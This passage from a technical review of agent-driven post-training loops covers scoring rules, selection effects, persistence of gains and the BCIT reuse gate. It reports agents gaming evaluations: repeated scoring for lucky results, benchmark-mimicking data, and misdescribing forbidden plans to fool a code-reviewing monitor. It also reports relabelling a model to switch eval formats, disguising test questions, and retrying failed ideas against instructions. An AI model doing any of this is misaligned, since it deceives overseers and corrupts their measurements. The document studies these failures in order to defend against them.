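$$c_b = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}$$

A rise from 0.60 to 0.80 gives *c* = 0.5. The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares, and it is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. Shares of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 have an ordinary average of 0.6 but an overall score of zero, so a method cannot score well by fitting one test and ignoring the others.

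Before training, an agent had to describe its method in writing, without including any results. One monitor, also a language model, read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or text from a stronger model. Another monitor checked that the description matched the code. The agent then submitted the trained weights to a separate evaluator, which returned only scores.

On all ten problems, the model trained with the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Methods that the researchers then chose from the leading ones also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and models trained with them behaved better in nearly all Petri audits. On the seven problems where experienced safety researchers had also proposed methods, the best agent method always scored higher than the best human one. The comparison favours the agents, because these safety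 researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score is the best of about 150 attempts.

The gains came with losses in general ability that the loop's check let through. The check rejected a model only if its whole confidence interval lay below the untrained model's. With 200 to 300 questions per test, a model could lose roughly 11 points and still pass. All ten winning models got worse at following instructions, as measured on IFEval, and five of them lost 9.5 to 12 points. Those five would count as harmful updates under the 2-percentage-point retention limit that Li and colleagues used.

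After the runs, another monitor searched the agents' full records, including their reasoning, for cheating, and a second model reviewed each suspicious case. They confirmed 39 attempts among 1,601 methods (2.4%), some of which fall into more than one group:

| What the agent did | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Scored the same model again, hoping that chance would raise the result | 26 |
| Wrote training data that imitated a benchmark's format | 10 |
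| Described a forbidden plan so that the reviewer would accept it | 8 |

Only one attempt reached the top three for its problem, a lucky repeat of a method that already worked. None became a reported result.

The 14% and 2.4% figures measure different things, so they don't show that Anthropic's newer agents are six times as honest. Rank and colleagues count flagged ten-hour runs, each of which can contain many attempts, while Chen and colleagues count individual flagged methods. Two thirds of Anthropic's cases are repeated scoring, which PostTrainBench's judge does not check for. Anthropic's agents also had no test questions to copy. The 2.4% includes only what the monitors caught, and Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

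### How selection shifts traits that nobody scores

A loop with honest agents and a sound score can still change a model in ways that nobody chose. Selecting for one quality also shifts any other trait that varies among the candidates and is correlated with the quality selected. The breeder's equation, from the genetics of plant and animal breeding, gives the size of the shift. In a form suited to a loop:

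$$\text{shift} = i \times r \times \sigma$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the trait among the candidates, and *r* is its correlation with the score that decides selection. The selection intensity *i* depends on how few candidates survive. For normally distributed scores, it is about 0.95 when two of six survive and about 1.42 when only the best of eight does.

Work on value dynamics, the study of how a model's values change in such feedback loops, tested this idea on two small open models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B. The experimenter first trained them to favour risky gambles or insecure code. In each round, a model wrote six answers to every prompt, a judge chose two, and the model trained on those. When two of six answers are chosen, *i* is close to 1, so the product *r* × σ is a good approximation. Across 367 rounds, this product accounted for 80% of the variation in how far the chosen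 answers differed from the full set. Training then tended to move the model to the average of the chosen answers.

Suppose half of a model's answers choose the risky gamble. Scoring a risky answer as 1 and a safe one as 0 gives a standard deviation of 0.5. If the judge's preferences have a correlation of 0.4 with risk, the expected shift is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, and the risky share rises to 70%. In the next round the standard deviation is √(0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 0.46, so with the same correlation the share rises by another 18 points to 88%. A small bias in the judge, such as favoring confident wording, would be enough to cause this, even though nobody asked it to reward risk.

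Spread and correlation measured in the first round also predicted where a run would end. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.118, against 0.431 for a forecast of no change. Two interventions, one on each quantity, also changed the course of a run, though each was tried only once. In one run, the model's answers had become nearly uniform, which left the judge nothing to choose between, and mixing in answers from the base model made the trait start moving again. In another, replacing the judge with a rule that always preferred the less risky answer reversed a strong drift towards risk. The forecasts were wrong mainly because the judge's correlation with the trait changed as the answers changed. In one group of runs that differed only in their random seed, this made the trait rise in some runs and fall in others.

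The experiment selected answers, but the same arithmetic should apply when a loop selects among trained models. Suppose the rates at which eight children refuse harmful requests have a standard deviation of 5 pp and a correlation of −0.4 with the development score. Promoting the top scorer would lower the refusal rate by 1.42 × 0.4 × 5 ≈ 2.8 pp on average. A builder can estimate the correlation by measuring the refusal rates of children the loop has already trained, including those it rejected.

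In a larger experiment by Chen and colleagues, such a correlation was strong enough to determine which models scored highest. Twelve agents spent a week improving a 32-billion-parameter model on ten kinds of safety at once. The highest-scoring version reached 48.02 but refused too many harmless requests. The best version within the limit on such refusals scored 21.61, and every submission that scored between these two exceeded the limit. Without the limit, the loop would have chosen a model that looked more than twice as safe largely because it was less willing to help.

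The search stayed within the limit but used all of it. The winning child's confidence interval for over-refusal only just touched the permitted level, and in a similar run on a 72-billion-parameter model, the winner passed by 0.001 on a ten-point scale. Anyone setting a retention limit can therefore expect the loop to use all of it whenever the trait trades off against the target.

### Protecting the score

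The most basic protection is to put the evaluator where the agents cannot change it. Written rules are weak protection because agents can forget them, as one did with the limits on its grading key. Chen and colleagues used operating system permissions instead. A separate user account owned the held-out data, and the agents' account could not read it. The evaluator also scored a model only if its training code had passed the monitor, and any edit to the code required a new approval.

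The evaluator also has to control every setting that affects the score. In one PostTrainBench run, Gemini 3 Pro trained a model with a different prompt format from the one the evaluation script would use. Without editing the script, it made the script switch formats by relabelling the model as a different type, and it reported this in its final message. An evaluator that sets the prompt format itself and accepts only weights would have prevented this. The evaluator can also recognise identical weights and return the original score, which stops agents from scoring one model repeatedly and keeping the best result.

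Agents can still fit the scores that an isolated evaluator returns. The team that closed 70.9% of the gap on one prompt-injection benchmark had never seen its questions. Using several benchmarks makes the scores harder to fit. Breaking a score down by task type, as NVIDIA recommends, can show which part has changed. The Amazon loop had such a breakdown, but the low equation score led its workers to pursue gains that did not transfer.

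The loop therefore needs an outside score that it rarely uses for decisions. In the main study by Chen and colleagues, the agents saw only the development scores. The researchers used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, and used Petri only to test the one they chose. In another experiment, agents wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and used Petri to guide the search. The resulting model scored 65% on that audit, close to the released model's 72%, but Petri could no longer serve as an independent check.

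Checking the outside score only rarely is risky, because the loop may spend weeks on worthless gains before anyone finds out. The Amazon loop detected its divergence after one round because it checked the outside score every round. One compromise is to split the outside data. Every few rounds, the loop compares its development gains with its gains on one part, and its owner keeps the other part unopened until the end. The comparison should use gains instead of absolute scores, since one test can be harder than the other by a constant amount without either being wrong.

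Contamination checks look for test questions in the training data. In a PostTrainBench run on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote its own filter, which searched the training text for more than 70 function names from the test. Such a filter catches plain copies, but it would miss questions altered the way Claude Opus 4.6 altered them on another occasion, when it added a suffix to the function names and kept the logic, descriptions and test cases. A judge model that reads the code can notice this, but a reworded question inside a large public dataset may escape both the filter and the judge. Questions written after the training data were collected give stronger evidence because the data can't contain copies of them, though they too become development data once the loop starts using them to select updates.

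## Why a past gain may not survive a change of parent

Even a sound score measures only how an update affected the parent it started from. Each promotion changes the parent, so the loop's older results are about models it no longer trains. A builder needs to know how far those results still apply, because the loop uses them to choose its next recipe and the final model builds on every promoted update.

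### Reuse and persistence

A past gain may not carry over or last, for two reasons. In a failure of reuse, a recipe that helped an earlier parent does not help the current one. In a failure of persistence, an update the loop has already promoted loses its value when later training changes the weights.

Let *P* be a parent, *u* and *v* two updates, and *s* a test score. *P*+*u*+*v* is the model that results from training with *u* first and *v* second. After *v*, the update *u* has two possible values:

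$$\text{value when reused} = s(P+v+u) - s(P+v)$$

$$\text{value that persists} = s(P+u+v) - s(P+v)$$

Both formulas subtract the score of a model trained with *v* alone, so they differ only in the order of training. Suppose *P* scores 50%, *u* alone raises this to 56%, and *v* alone to 54%. If training with *v* and then *u* gives 55%, reusing *u* adds only 1 point over *v* alone. If training with *u* and then *v* gives 58%, a promoted *u* still adds 4 points, down from its original 6.

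Scoring *P*+*u*+*v* against *P* mixes the value of *u* with the effect *v* would have had alone, so a harmful *v* makes *u* look as if it no longer helps. The formulas also assume that *u* stands for the same training data each time. In many recipes, the parent writes or filters the data, so the same recipe produces a different update when the parent changes.

### When the errors have changed

The simplest reason for a failed reuse is that an earlier update has already fixed the weakness. *TransHarness* (2026), which studies changes to the software around an agent, splits the effect of a change into two factors:

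$$\text{effect} = a \times c$$

Here *a* is the share of tasks on which the change makes a difference, and *c* is the average change in score on those tasks. Suppose a recipe teaches a model to convert units. If unit errors affect 20% of questions and the recipe fixes half of them, it adds 10 percentage points. If another update has since reduced unit errors to 4% of questions, the same recipe adds 2 percentage points. It may add nothing if the remaining errors have a different cause, because *c* then falls to zero. The formula fits training only loosely, since new weights can also change answers that were already correct.

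ImproveAnyTask ran into this problem on the SuperGPQA benchmark, where its already post-trained model ended 2 points below its starting score. Yao and colleagues report three failed attempts. For the second, the agent prepared 15,000 examples that matched the model's own way of answering, and 89.1% of them repeated answers the model already got right. Such examples would contribute nothing in GRPO, because equal rewards cancel out, but in supervised fine-tuning they still change the weights and can do damage without teaching the model anything. The third attempt used 1,000 examples, 80% of them corrections, and also failed. Yao and colleagues suggest poorly matched data and forgetting as explanations but do not settle on one.

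The remaining errors may also need different training. In the same system's 100-hour run on IFEval, the agent trained C7, the best child, on examples that included reasoning about each constraint and a check of the answer. It then trained C8 on a narrower set about precision constraints, and accuracy fell. Narrow training had also failed at C4, yet C6, which was trained to fix the errors left over from C5, became part of the successful line. It's unclear from this run whether C8 failed because C7 had different errors or because the data were too narrow, since both changed at once.

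### Why the order of training matters

Two updates can also interfere in the weights, even when they concern different skills. Sweeney (2026), in *Commutator Memory*, works out the smallest case, in which a model takes one training step on dataset A and one on dataset B. The gradient *g* gives the direction in which the loss (the training error) rises fastest, and a step of size η moves the weights θ against it. Training on A first means that the model computes the gradient for B at slightly different weights. The Hessian *H*, which describes how a gradient changes as the weights move, gives the correction:

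$$\theta_{AB} \approx \theta_0 - \eta(g_A + g_B) + \eta^2 H_B g_A$$

Reversing the order swaps A and B in the last term, so the two final models differ by:

$$\theta_{AB} - \theta_{BA} \approx \eta^2 (H_B g_A - H_A g_B)$$

Both orders therefore produce the same main change, and the difference comes from how training on each dataset alters the effect of training on the other. Sweeney tested the formula on four models with roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters, using pairs of text sources such as code and news. The formula correctly identified which of two models had been trained in which order in 92% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

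These experiments used one to eight very small steps, and the trace faded with further training. Order can matter more with AdamW, the optimizer used in much post-training, because it carries information forward from earlier steps. Its order effect grows with η instead of η². The formula explains why order matters, but it can't predict the effect of swapping two updates that each take thousands of steps.

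In longer training runs, the order of training affects task scores, but the results don't give a general rule for choosing it. *Positional Cognitive Specialization* (2026) taught a model a new language by training its front and rear layers in separate stages. Training the rear layers first reduced performance on translation into the new language by almost 10%, while training the front layers first reduced it only slightly. For comprehension tasks, training the rear layers first worked best. The layers trained most recently lost less than those trained earlier, which suggests forgetting. But *Adapting Large Language Models via Multi-Task Learning* (2026), which trained an 8-billion-parameter model to detect mental health problems, emotion and sentiment in turn, concluded that early specialization helps the main task.

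*The Parts Are Greater Than the Sum* (2026) optimizes the order of tasks. Its method assigns a penalty for interference to each ordered pair of tasks, and adds another for ending on a task likely to damage what the model has already learned. A loop that promotes one update at a time cannot optimize the order this way, because it settles the order before the later updates are known.

An update may also depend on parts of the model that later updates change. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) tests for dependence between layers by joining the early layers of one model to the late layers of another with the same ancestor. In several instruction-following models, the changes in the late layers depended heavily on the model's own early layers. A later update could therefore disable those changes by altering only the early layers, although the experiment did not include later updates.

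### When the next stage trains on the model's own answers

The best evidence on whether a gain persists comes from the common practice of supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own answers, and those answers depend on the earlier fine-tuning.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether models that lead after supervised fine-tuning still lead after reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned models on logic puzzles with different objectives, then gave all of them the same reinforcement learning. The ranking of the 19 trained models changed considerably between the two stages. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the best objective after fine-tuning trained only on words to which the model already gave a high probability. A loop that scored models only after fine-tuning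 would have promoted the resulting model, but after reinforcement learning it was the worst of all, below the one from ordinary fine-tuning.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to training solutions that the model would almost never write itself. Suppose a solution goes from step A to B and then C. The model that wrote the data takes those steps with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, while the model in training gives them probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2. The ratio for the continuation is then 0.02/0.72, or about 0.03. Reinforcement learning will rarely reach B and C from A, so practice on that path is mostly wasted. Their method, PEAR, uses such ratios to reduce the weight of the affected training words. It raised Qwen3-1.7B-Base's post-reinforcement-learning score on the puzzles from 13.1% to 38.3%. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the reweighting also changes how strongly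 the model trains on each example.

Other work finds the same reversal with different methods. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) reports that repeating a small set of examples gives higher scores after fine-tuning than using more varied data, but can leave the model worse after reinforcement learning. In *PriFT* (2026), a fine-tuning method called DFT produced a stronger model than standard fine-tuning did, but that model gained less from the next stage.

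The immediate score can also understate an update's value. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) describes reinforcement learning from four checkpoints of the same fine-tuning run. At around 2,000 steps, the checkpoint's own score had risen only moderately, but reinforcement learning from it produced much better results than from earlier checkpoints. A loop that requires a strict minimum gain could reject an update whose main benefit is making the next one work.

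These studies give every branch the same next stage, which makes their comparisons fair. But they cover only one change of training method, while a loop may repeat similar updates many times.

### Third Eye: what one more update does

*Third Eye* (Dutta, Padala and colleagues, 2026) studies models that repeatedly train on their own corrected answers. It covers five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, tested on school mathematics and short Python programs.

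Each run starts with a parent model attempting a set of training problems. It gets up to eight further attempts at each problem it fails, and a program keeps only the corrections that give the right answer or pass the tests. The researchers form three different batches of two corrected problems each, then use LoRA to train three children from this parent, one on each batch. Each child then finds and corrects its own failures and trains on two of its corrections to produce a grandchild. The researchers repeat this second update three times per child.

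The study has 64 runs, with 192 children and 576 grandchildren in total. Each run uses one set of questions to select the best child and a separate set to score all the models, so a lucky result in selection doesn't inflate the final score. All three children in a run receive further updates, including those that would not have been selected.

The score is the average change in accuracy *a* on three tests, relative to the original parent *M*₀:

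$$U(M) = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{r}\left[a_r(M) - a_r(M_0)\right]$$

The target test contains new problems from the benchmark used in training. The out-of-distribution test uses related but different problems, from MATH-500 or HumanEval. The retention test, MMLU, covers general knowledge. For Llama-3.2-3B, the selected children's scores changed by +0.68, −0.51 and +0.68 pp on the three tests, so *U* was +0.28 pp. After the next update, the changes were −5.76, −4.39 and +0.68 pp, and *U* was −3.16 pp.

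The main comparison pools the 32 runs on Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. The selected children averaged +0.02 percentage points (pp), and their grandchildren averaged −1.76 pp. The interval for this 1.78 pp drop is 0.68 to 2.88 pp, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Nearly all of it comes from Llama. The last three columns of the table give the change from child to grandchild in pp.

| Model | *U* after first update | *U* after next update | Target | Out of distribution | Retention |
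|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | −0.25 | −0.36 | −0.74 | +0.79 | −0.37 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +0.28 | −3.16 | −6.45 | −3.88 | −0.01 |
| SmolLM3-3B | −3.41 | −7.67 | −6.46 | −6.00 | −0.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.44 | −1.12 | −0.90 | −0.59 | −0.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −3.42 | −5.92 | −4.30 | −2.38 | −0.83 |

The further decline is clear for SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. The result for Qwen3-8B is inconclusive, since its average change was −0.68 pp, with an interval from −1.91 to +0.63 pp. Size doesn't explain the pattern, because both Qwen models changed little and both Llama models lost several points.

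The three models that declined most did so mainly in the skills the updates were meant to improve. A loop that tested only general knowledge after each update would have missed almost all of the damage. If a loop works on several skills and moves on to SQL after promoting an update for finance, it therefore has to treat the finance score as a retention metric to detect whether the earlier gain has lasted.

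Four of the five models were already worse than their parents after the first update. For Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, the pooled result was +0.02 pp when Dutta and colleagues used the selected child and −0.69 pp when they averaged all three children. Selection had therefore made a slightly harmful procedure look neutral. After the next update the loss was larger, with grandchildren averaging −2.06 pp.

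Only a small part of the study is informative about whether a gain persists. Two of the ten combinations of model and task, both on Python, had an average gain after the first update. Qwen3-4B gained 1.73 pp and still had 1.61 pp after the next update, while Llama-3.2-3B gained 1.19 pp and ended 1.23 pp below its parent. Each average comes from eight runs. Among individual runs on both tasks, seven of the nine Llama runs that began with a gain ended with a loss, but none of the eight such Qwen runs did.

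### What caused the loss

A change in output format explains some of the loss. The scoring program marks an answer wrong if it cannot find a clear number, even if the reasoning is right. For Llama-3.2-3B, this happened with 2.34% of the parent's answers to the school mathematics test, 4.49% after the first update and 10.19% after the next. For SmolLM3-3B, the rate rose from 3.12% to 4.69% and then 15.12%. Dutta and colleagues did not repair and rescore these answers, so it is unclear how much of the loss comes from formatting and how much from worse mathematics.

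They also ran a crossed test to separate two other causes, damage in the weights and worse training data. They took batches of corrections written by the parent and by its child, and trained both models on both batches:

| | Parent's corrections | Child's corrections |
|---|---|---|
| **Train the parent** | parent, own data | parent, child's data |
| **Train the child** | child, parent's data | child, own data |

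If the first update made the weights more fragile, the child should lose more than the parent from the same batch. If the child writes worse training data, its batch should do more harm to both models. The child did worse than the parent after training on either batch, by 0.47 pp with the parent's corrections and 1.10 pp with its own. But the intervals run from −3.02 to +2.03 pp and from −3.85 to +1.72 pp, so either model could be the more fragile. The comparison of data sources is also flawed because the two kinds of batches came from different computing set-ups.

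The crossed test is also the only part of the study in which the parent receives the second update without the first. The main result compares grandchildren with the untouched parent, so it cannot show whether the first gain was lost or the second update would have harmed any model. The recipe may do some harm each time it is applied. In the crossed test's smaller set of 16 parents, one update changed the parent by −0.44 pp and the next changed the child by −1.20 pp, but both intervals include zero.

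Changing the recipe did not clearly help. Compared with the usual 50 training steps, using 10 steps changed the result by +0.47 pp and using 25 changed it by −0.28 pp. Pooling more of the child's corrections added 0.29 pp. All three intervals include zero. Replacing the model's own corrections with the benchmark's reference solutions lowered the score by 11.56 pp, even though the solutions were correct and addressed the same problems.

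The reference solutions had only 41% to 61% as many tokens (words or pieces of words) per example. After training on them, Llama-3.2-3B wrote Python that failed to parse on 18.55% of the target problems, compared with 1.66% after training on its own corrections. A loop that reuses a training recipe but changes the source of its answers may therefore apply a very different update.

The update in this study is very different from those in most loops. Each model trained on two examples, each repeated 200 times, while one recipe in ImproveAnyTask used 69,900 examples. The findings in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* suggest that such repetition could make a model overspecialize. *Third Eye* shows that the next update can turn a small gain into a loss, but it doesn't show how often this happens with ordinary training data.

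### The same update on many parents

There is even less evidence on reusing an update on a different parent. Li and colleagues built their system on the premise that a gain is specific to the parent on which it was measured, but their retrospective study tested 24 different updates once each and never tried one update on several parents. A clean test would apply one update, with identical data and settings, to many parents. It would need several random seeds for each parent because results vary by chance. If single runs have a standard deviation of 1 pp from chance alone, the average of four runs still has a standard error of 0.5 pp, so two parents could easily appear to differ by a point when they don't.

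No published study appears to have done this with full-sized updates while measuring task accuracy. The closest is *Target-Independent Micro-Interventions for Predicting Training Response Across Language-Model Families* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026), which used 27 versions of a model from each of five families, 135 in all. Versions within a family differed only in their earlier training, which was up to eight rounds on simple synthetic tasks such as reversing sequences or standardizing dates. The researchers then applied the same four updates to every version, starting each from a fresh copy. Each update was eight training steps on 32 examples of mathematics, Python, science or reading questions.

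In five runs on each of the 27 versions within one family, GLM-4-9B, the science update's effect on science questions always had the same sign. The effects differed much more between families. Allowing a statistical model to fit a separate response to each update for each family, instead of a common response, reduced its squared prediction error by 48.0% for the science update but only 0.3% for the mathematics update. How well a result transfers thus seems to depend on the update as well as on the parent.

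This is mildly reassuring for a loop that stays with one family of models, but the versions within each family were very similar. A few rounds of synthetic training change a model much less than several full promotions do. The study also measured the probability that models assigned to correct text, not the share of correct answers, and it ran most updates only once per version.

The same paper proves that matching benchmark scores are not enough to determine whether a past result applies to a new parent. Suppose two parents have identical scores, and an update adds 4 points to one and takes 2 from the other. A forecast based only on scores must be the same for both, so it will be wrong by at least 3 points for one of them. Records of past updates therefore need to include how the parent was trained as well as its scores.

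Two other experiments each cover part of the clean test. *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests seven data recipes, found with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on a 7-billion-parameter one. Their order mostly held, with a rank correlation of 0.82, but the third-best recipe on the small model came fifth on the large one. The top three on the large model were within 0.2 points of each other. A ranking like this can help a loop choose what to try first, but it doesn't show that the best recipe will improve a new parent.

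*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) comes closer to the required design. It crosses many checkpoints of a teacher model with many checkpoints of a student, trains each pair with three student seeds, and measures how far the student picks up the teacher's preference for elephants. For the small model Pythia-160M, multiplying one number for the teacher checkpoint by another for the student checkpoint predicted 97% of the variation, even on a seed not used to estimate those numbers. This suggests that a parent can respond consistently to one kind of training, but whether the same holds for useful skills is untested.

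Changing the data can matter as much as changing the parent. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) describes a fine-tuning recipe that rarely failed in its published form but failed in most runs when adapted to new data. A loop that reuses a recipe often changes both the parent and the data. When it changes both, no one can tell from its records which change caused a failure.

### Restarting every round from one base

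The Amazon loop avoids a change of parent because its workers start every round from the same base model. The loop carries forward only text. The meta agent updates a standing recipe, which later workers use as their default, and keeps a list of failed approaches and the round in which each one failed.

Shi and colleagues adopted this design after an earlier one failed. In the earlier system, separate agents for data, training and evaluation passed intermediate results to one another. According to Shi and colleagues, as the agents built on those results, unnoticed variation accumulated along with the intended changes, until it was no longer possible to tell which recipes were better. They give no measurements from the failed system. The new design also replaced specialized agents with identical ones, so the improvement can't be credited to the fixed base alone.

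When every round starts from the same base model, there are no promoted weights for a later update to damage. It is also easier to judge whether a result from round 1 can be reused in round 4, since both rounds have the same starting model. But the standing recipe still changes. Suppose a learning rate worked well in round 1 and the loop later doubles the amount of data. The old learning rate may now be too high. Any part of a recipe can lose its value when the other parts change, and only a new run of the whole recipe will show whether it has.

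The main drawback of restarting is repeated training. Suppose a loop finds five useful additions, each of which needs one day of training. A loop that continues from its latest child spends five days on the five winning runs. A loop that restarts must also repeat the earlier additions in each run, so its winning runs take 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 days, or 15 days in total. The difference is smaller when the changes alter settings or replace data instead of adding to the training.

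Restarting from a fixed base also makes it harder to address the latest model's errors. ImproveAnyTask gained more than 10 points on IFEval between C3 and C7 by training each new parent on data chosen for its errors. A loop that restarts can include the same stages in one long recipe, but the model will make somewhat different errors each time, and data written for one run's errors may not suit the next run. No published experiment compares restarting with continuing from the latest model using the same agent, budget and task.

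A builder can continue from each child during the search and occasionally retrain the original base with the accumulated recipe. If the retrained model scores as well as the latest child, the recipe does not depend on one lucky sequence of weights. If it scores much worse, the recipe is missing something that the sequence of updates contributed, and the loop's records are a poor guide to training any other parent.

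## Deciding from records whether to reject, test or train

A loop that has run for some time holds records of updates that helped an earlier parent. It can ignore them, copy the most successful one, or check whether each still applies before running full training. Li and colleagues at Alibaba Cloud built Boundary-Calibrated Intervention Transfer (BCIT) to make this check. BCIT compares one candidate update with the current parent and decides whether to reject the candidate, test it in a short trial, or train it in full. It is a gate, a rule fixed in advance that a candidate must pass before the next step. Any resulting child must still pass a separate promotion rule.

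### What a record holds

A BCIT record ties a past gain to the circumstances in which it occurred. Each record covers a single change to the data or settings, so that the gain has one identifiable cause. The paper gives this example:

| Part of the record | Example |
|---|---|
| Change | Add 260 SQL examples with written reasoning to the standard fine-tuning mixture |
| Required conditions | SQLite databases that run; correct query results as the main score; a compatible parent family and training stage |
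| Named conflicts | A different SQL dialect or database system; an incompatible output format; no access to the databases |
| Provenance | Hashes of the data, settings, evaluator, result and run identifier |

The record also describes the source context, which consists of the parent, its training data, the test and the training stage. People must write the conditions and conflicts before anyone sees how the update performs on the current parent. A program then compares the record with a structured description of that parent, without access to the results the gate is meant to predict.

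Each record also carries a grade for the quality of its evidence:

| Grade | Evidence for the past gain | Weight *d* |
|---|---|---|
| A | Repeated comparisons with a matched control | 1.00 |
| B | One matched comparison within the project | 0.75 |
| C | An outside result or recipe with a verified source | 0.50 |

An anecdote gets no grade and can't authorize training.

### From a record to a decision

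BCIT turns the record into two numbers between 0 and 1. Source strength *S* combines the size of the past gain with the quality of the evidence:

$$S = d \times \min\left(1, \max\left(0, \frac{\delta}{2}\right)\right)$$

Here δ is the gain on the original task in percentage points. If repeated runs give a confidence interval, BCIT uses the interval's lower end as δ. A gain of 2 points or more gets the maximum score before weighting. A single matched comparison showing a gain of 1.2 points gives *S* = 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45.

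Compatibility *A* is the mean of five fields:

- the task belongs to the same family of abilities
- the declared training data are available and are the same data
- the required software and hardware are available
- the current parent is compatible
- the evaluator and output format are compatible

A match counts 1, a mismatch 0 and an unresolved field 0.5. The overall score is the product of the two numbers:

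$$Q = S \times A$$

A named conflict overrides the score. Missing information never counts as a conflict, only as an unresolved field. The loop first discards any candidate whose data, settings, training code or evaluator it can't reproduce, then applies these lines in order:

```
Candidate with a past result
    named conflict, or Q below 0.30        -> reject
    Q at least 0.70, and grade A           -> train
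    a faithful short trial is possible     -> test
    otherwise                              -> reject

New proposal with no past result
    named conflict                         -> reject
    a faithful short trial is possible     -> test
    otherwise                              -> reject
```

A faithful trial starts from the current parent and resembles the full run closely enough to be informative. Li and colleagues set the two thresholds before the main audit, using separate candidates. Three of the cases below are their illustrations, and the poor-match case is an additional invented example.

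| Case | *S* | *A* | Conflict | *Q* | Decision | Additive score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL reasoning data, repeated evidence | 1.00 | 0.80 | no | 0.80 | train | 0.93 |
| Finance training at a low learning rate, one comparison | 0.45 | 0.90 | no | 0.41 | test | 0.78 |
| Function-calling data with the wrong output format | 0.90 | 0.80 | yes | 0.72 | reject | 0.57 |
| Strong past gain, poor match | 1.00 | 0.20 | no | 0.20 | reject | 0.73 |

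Without the veto, the function-calling update would have gone straight to training, since its evidence has grade A and its *Q* is above 0.70. The last column shows scores under the additive rule that Li and colleagues use as their main comparison, which averages *S*, *A* and a third term that is 1 if there is no conflict and 0 if there is one. The poorly matched update scores 0.73 because its strong past gain and lack of a conflict make up for four mismatched fields. The additive rule has its own thresholds, so its scores can't be compared with the thresholds of 0.30 and 0.70.

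The treatment of missing information is sensible. If all five fields are unresolved, *A* is 0.5, and even an update with the strongest possible evidence gets a *Q* of 0.50. The loop then tests the update instead of deciding from incomplete records.

The gate handles the parent less well, even though a changed parent is the reason for having the gate. Parent compatibility is only one of five fields, so if the other four match, an incompatible parent lowers *A* only to 0.80, and a well-supported update still goes to full training without a trial. The veto prevents this only if whoever wrote the record listed the parent among the required conditions, as in the SQL example. A builder can make that condition compulsory in every record. The SQL case also shows why direct training is risky. In the earlier retrospective study of 24 updates, an update with the same name as the one in that case lowered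 the SQL score by 2.25 percentage points, or nine questions out of 400.

BCIT treats past failures more harshly than past successes. A negative δ gives *S* = 0, so *Q* is 0 and BCIT rejects the update regardless of the current parent. But a failure depends on its parent as much as a success does, and an update that hurt an early parent might help a later one.

One practical argument for this asymmetry is that agents can be too willing to retry failed ideas. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) reports that agents in production repeatedly retried configurations that had already failed, reasoning that "this time the context is different". In one system, agents tested training for 100 epochs (passes through the data) at least six times, although they had written instructions not to retry it because it caused overfitting. A changed parent can be a good reason to repeat an experiment, but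 it is also an easy excuse. BCIT doesn't leave that judgment to the agent, which can reopen a failed idea only by submitting it as a new proposal and putting it through a trial.

### New proposals and a frozen library

When the records don't cover the current problem, or progress stalls, an agent may write up to three new proposals per run. Each specifies one main change, its expected effect, its conditions and conflicts, and a trial plan. The agent can't alter the evaluators or rewards. Since a new proposal has no past result, BCIT assigns it no source strength, and it can reach full training only through a trial.

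The library of records stays fixed during a run. The loop writes new results to a separate history, which it can also read. When it rejects a candidate, it records the reason but not an effect, because nobody knows what the update would have done. After the run, the new entries are reviewed for provenance, duplicates and contradictions before they are added to the library.

The loop can detect bad updates it authorized but not good ones it rejected, because rejected candidates never go through full training. A builder could estimate how often the loop rejects good updates by fully training a small random sample of the rejected candidates.

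### A blind audit of 24 updates

Li and colleagues measured both errors in an audit by training all 24 candidates in full, regardless of the gate's decisions. They applied every rule to the same records and fixed its decisions before the results were known. If a rule called for a trial, a preset fallback turned this into a yes or no. By the paper's labels, 10 of the updates were beneficial, 8 harmful and 6 neutral.

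| Rule | Harmful authorized (of 8) | Beneficial authorized (of 10) | Neutral authorized (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCIT | 2 | 9 | 3 |
| Additive score with veto | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| BCIT without the veto | 4 | 9 | 3 |
| Additive score | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Compatibility alone | 5 | 8 | 4 |
| Source strength alone | 6 | 9 | 4 |
| BCIT without conditions specific to each candidate | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| Reuse everything | 8 | 10 | 6 |

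The conditions written for each candidate made the largest difference. Without them, BCIT authorized four more harmful updates, and without the veto it authorized two more. With the veto kept in both rules, multiplying instead of adding changed the outcome for only one harmful and one beneficial update. A builder short of time should therefore focus on writing good conditions before refining the formula.

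The audit is too small to show whether BCIT beats the additive rule. The two rules disagreed on three harmful updates, and each time the additive rule authorized the update and BCIT did not. If the rules were equally good, all three disagreements would favor the same rule one time in four, which gives the reported *p* = 0.25. The 95% interval for the share of harmful updates authorized is 3% to 65% for BCIT and 24% to 92% for the additive rule.

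Another problem is that six of the updates labeled neutral, described earlier, don't fit the paper's own definition. Three are harmful, and the other three are either beneficial or harmful. BCIT and the additive rule authorized the same three of these six, but the paper doesn't identify which three.

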